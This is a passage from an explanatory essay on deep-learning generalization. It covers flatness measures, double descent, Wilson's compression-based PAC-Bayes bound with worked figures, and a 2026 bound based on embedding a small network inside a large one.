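The natural fix is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot change. For example, raising w₂ by 10% instead of by 0.1 gives an error of 0.01 at both settings. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derived a scale-free definition from a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of generalization bound. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses Fisher information, which measures a change in the weights by its effect on the network's predictions.

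This answers Dinh's objection to the definition, but it doesn't prove that flatness predicts generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compared many modern networks using measures unaffected by rescaling. Flatter networks generalized better in some narrow settings, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular recipe. The link was much weaker for vision transformers, and it disappeared when all the models were considered together. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness partly reflects how complex a function the network has learned, so flatter is not always better. Flatness also can't distinguish between the perfect fits in the two-parameter example, because the error surface has the same curvature at all of them.

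Imaizumi and Johannes Schmidt-Hieber studied the shape of the error surface more generally. According to JST, they proved that if the surface has a certain structure around its minima, training will probably stay near one of them, and that this prevents overfitting. Their bound on the test error depends on the shape of the surface and not on the number of parameters, which departs from the classical rule. Applying the bound to a particular network would still require checking that its error surface has the required structure.

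### Does it deserve the name "mystery"?

The word "mystery" was in use before Okanohara's second volume came out. Imaizumi's talk of December 2021 had a slide titled "The mystery of deep learning". Neither Okanohara's post on Suzuki's slides nor the book's library records show which explanation he favours.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the effects described so far are not so mysterious. Double descent goes back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that it also occurs in ordinary linear regression, where the error peaks just where the model can barely fit the data. Wilson also repeated the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, an older method that doesn't learn features. It too fitted the wrong labels perfectly and still generalized reasonably well.

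Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. Suppose the student fits the spring readings with a polynomial in the weight, with powers up to the 150th, and penalizes higher powers more. The polynomial will be a line if the readings lie on one, but it can still use the high powers to pass through every reading if they are pure noise.

A long-established theorem describes such models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

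test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here P is the weight one gives the chosen model before seeing the data. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole class of models. A common choice gives more weight to models that compress into smaller files, and ln(1/P) is then about 0.69 times the compressed size in bits.

With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to one kilobyte has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. Small Inception, stored in full at 32 bits per parameter, would get a bound of about 1,900 points, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten categories can't usually be smaller than about 21 kilobytes, because it has to contain the labels. Its bound is 107 points, which is also useless, as it should be for random labels. The theorem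 thus separates true labels from random ones, which capacity could not do. It also gives useful bounds for real networks. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, compressed one with millions of parameters and proved an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make the best case against explanations of this kind, though they argue against appeals to simplicity in general. Classical theorems are about the simplicity of a class of models. In the newer accounts, a single network counts as simple if it has small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking such a property to good predictions. Description length also depends on the encoding, just as the smallest fit in the two-parameter example depended on the units.

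Wilson's bound is closer to a classical theorem than to the missing one. There are at most 2^8,000 files of one kilobyte, so anyone who fixes the file format beforehand and finds a good fit among them has chosen from a limited class. The bound would hold just as well for a format that gave wildly wiggling functions the shortest files. It shows that a compressible network with a low training error will generalize, so good predictions from an overparameterized model no longer seem mysterious in themselves. It doesn't explain why training on photographs should produce a compressible network, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions.

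Wilson suspects that the networks themselves mostly explain why they predict well, and that gradient descent plays a minor part. He cites experiments in which researchers guessed parameters at random until the training error was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This would fail in the two-parameter example, since a random choice among the perfect fits is unlikely to land near (1, 2). Networks may differ because far more of their parameter settings correspond to simple functions. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) gives some indirect support. In ResNets of increasing width, the number of directions in which the data firmly fix the parameters rose up to the peak of double descent and then fell, as did the test error.

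In October 2026 there was a proof along these lines. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network chosen completely at random from all those that fit the data, and assume that some much smaller network could explain the same data. A large network can imitate the small one with a few of its units and keep the rest switched off. The outgoing weights of a switched-off unit can have any value, so one small network corresponds to an enormous number of large ones, which outnumber the perfect fits that predict badly. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one W and D, the error is at most about

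w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 4 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 20, the product is 800,000, while the large network has about 20 million weights. So the guarantee needs far fewer examples than parameters, although it still weakens as the large network grows. Wrong labels weaken it much more. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly that share times the width, so with 1% wrong labels it says nothing useful once the network is 100 units wide. The networks of Zhang and colleagues coped with far more label noise than that.
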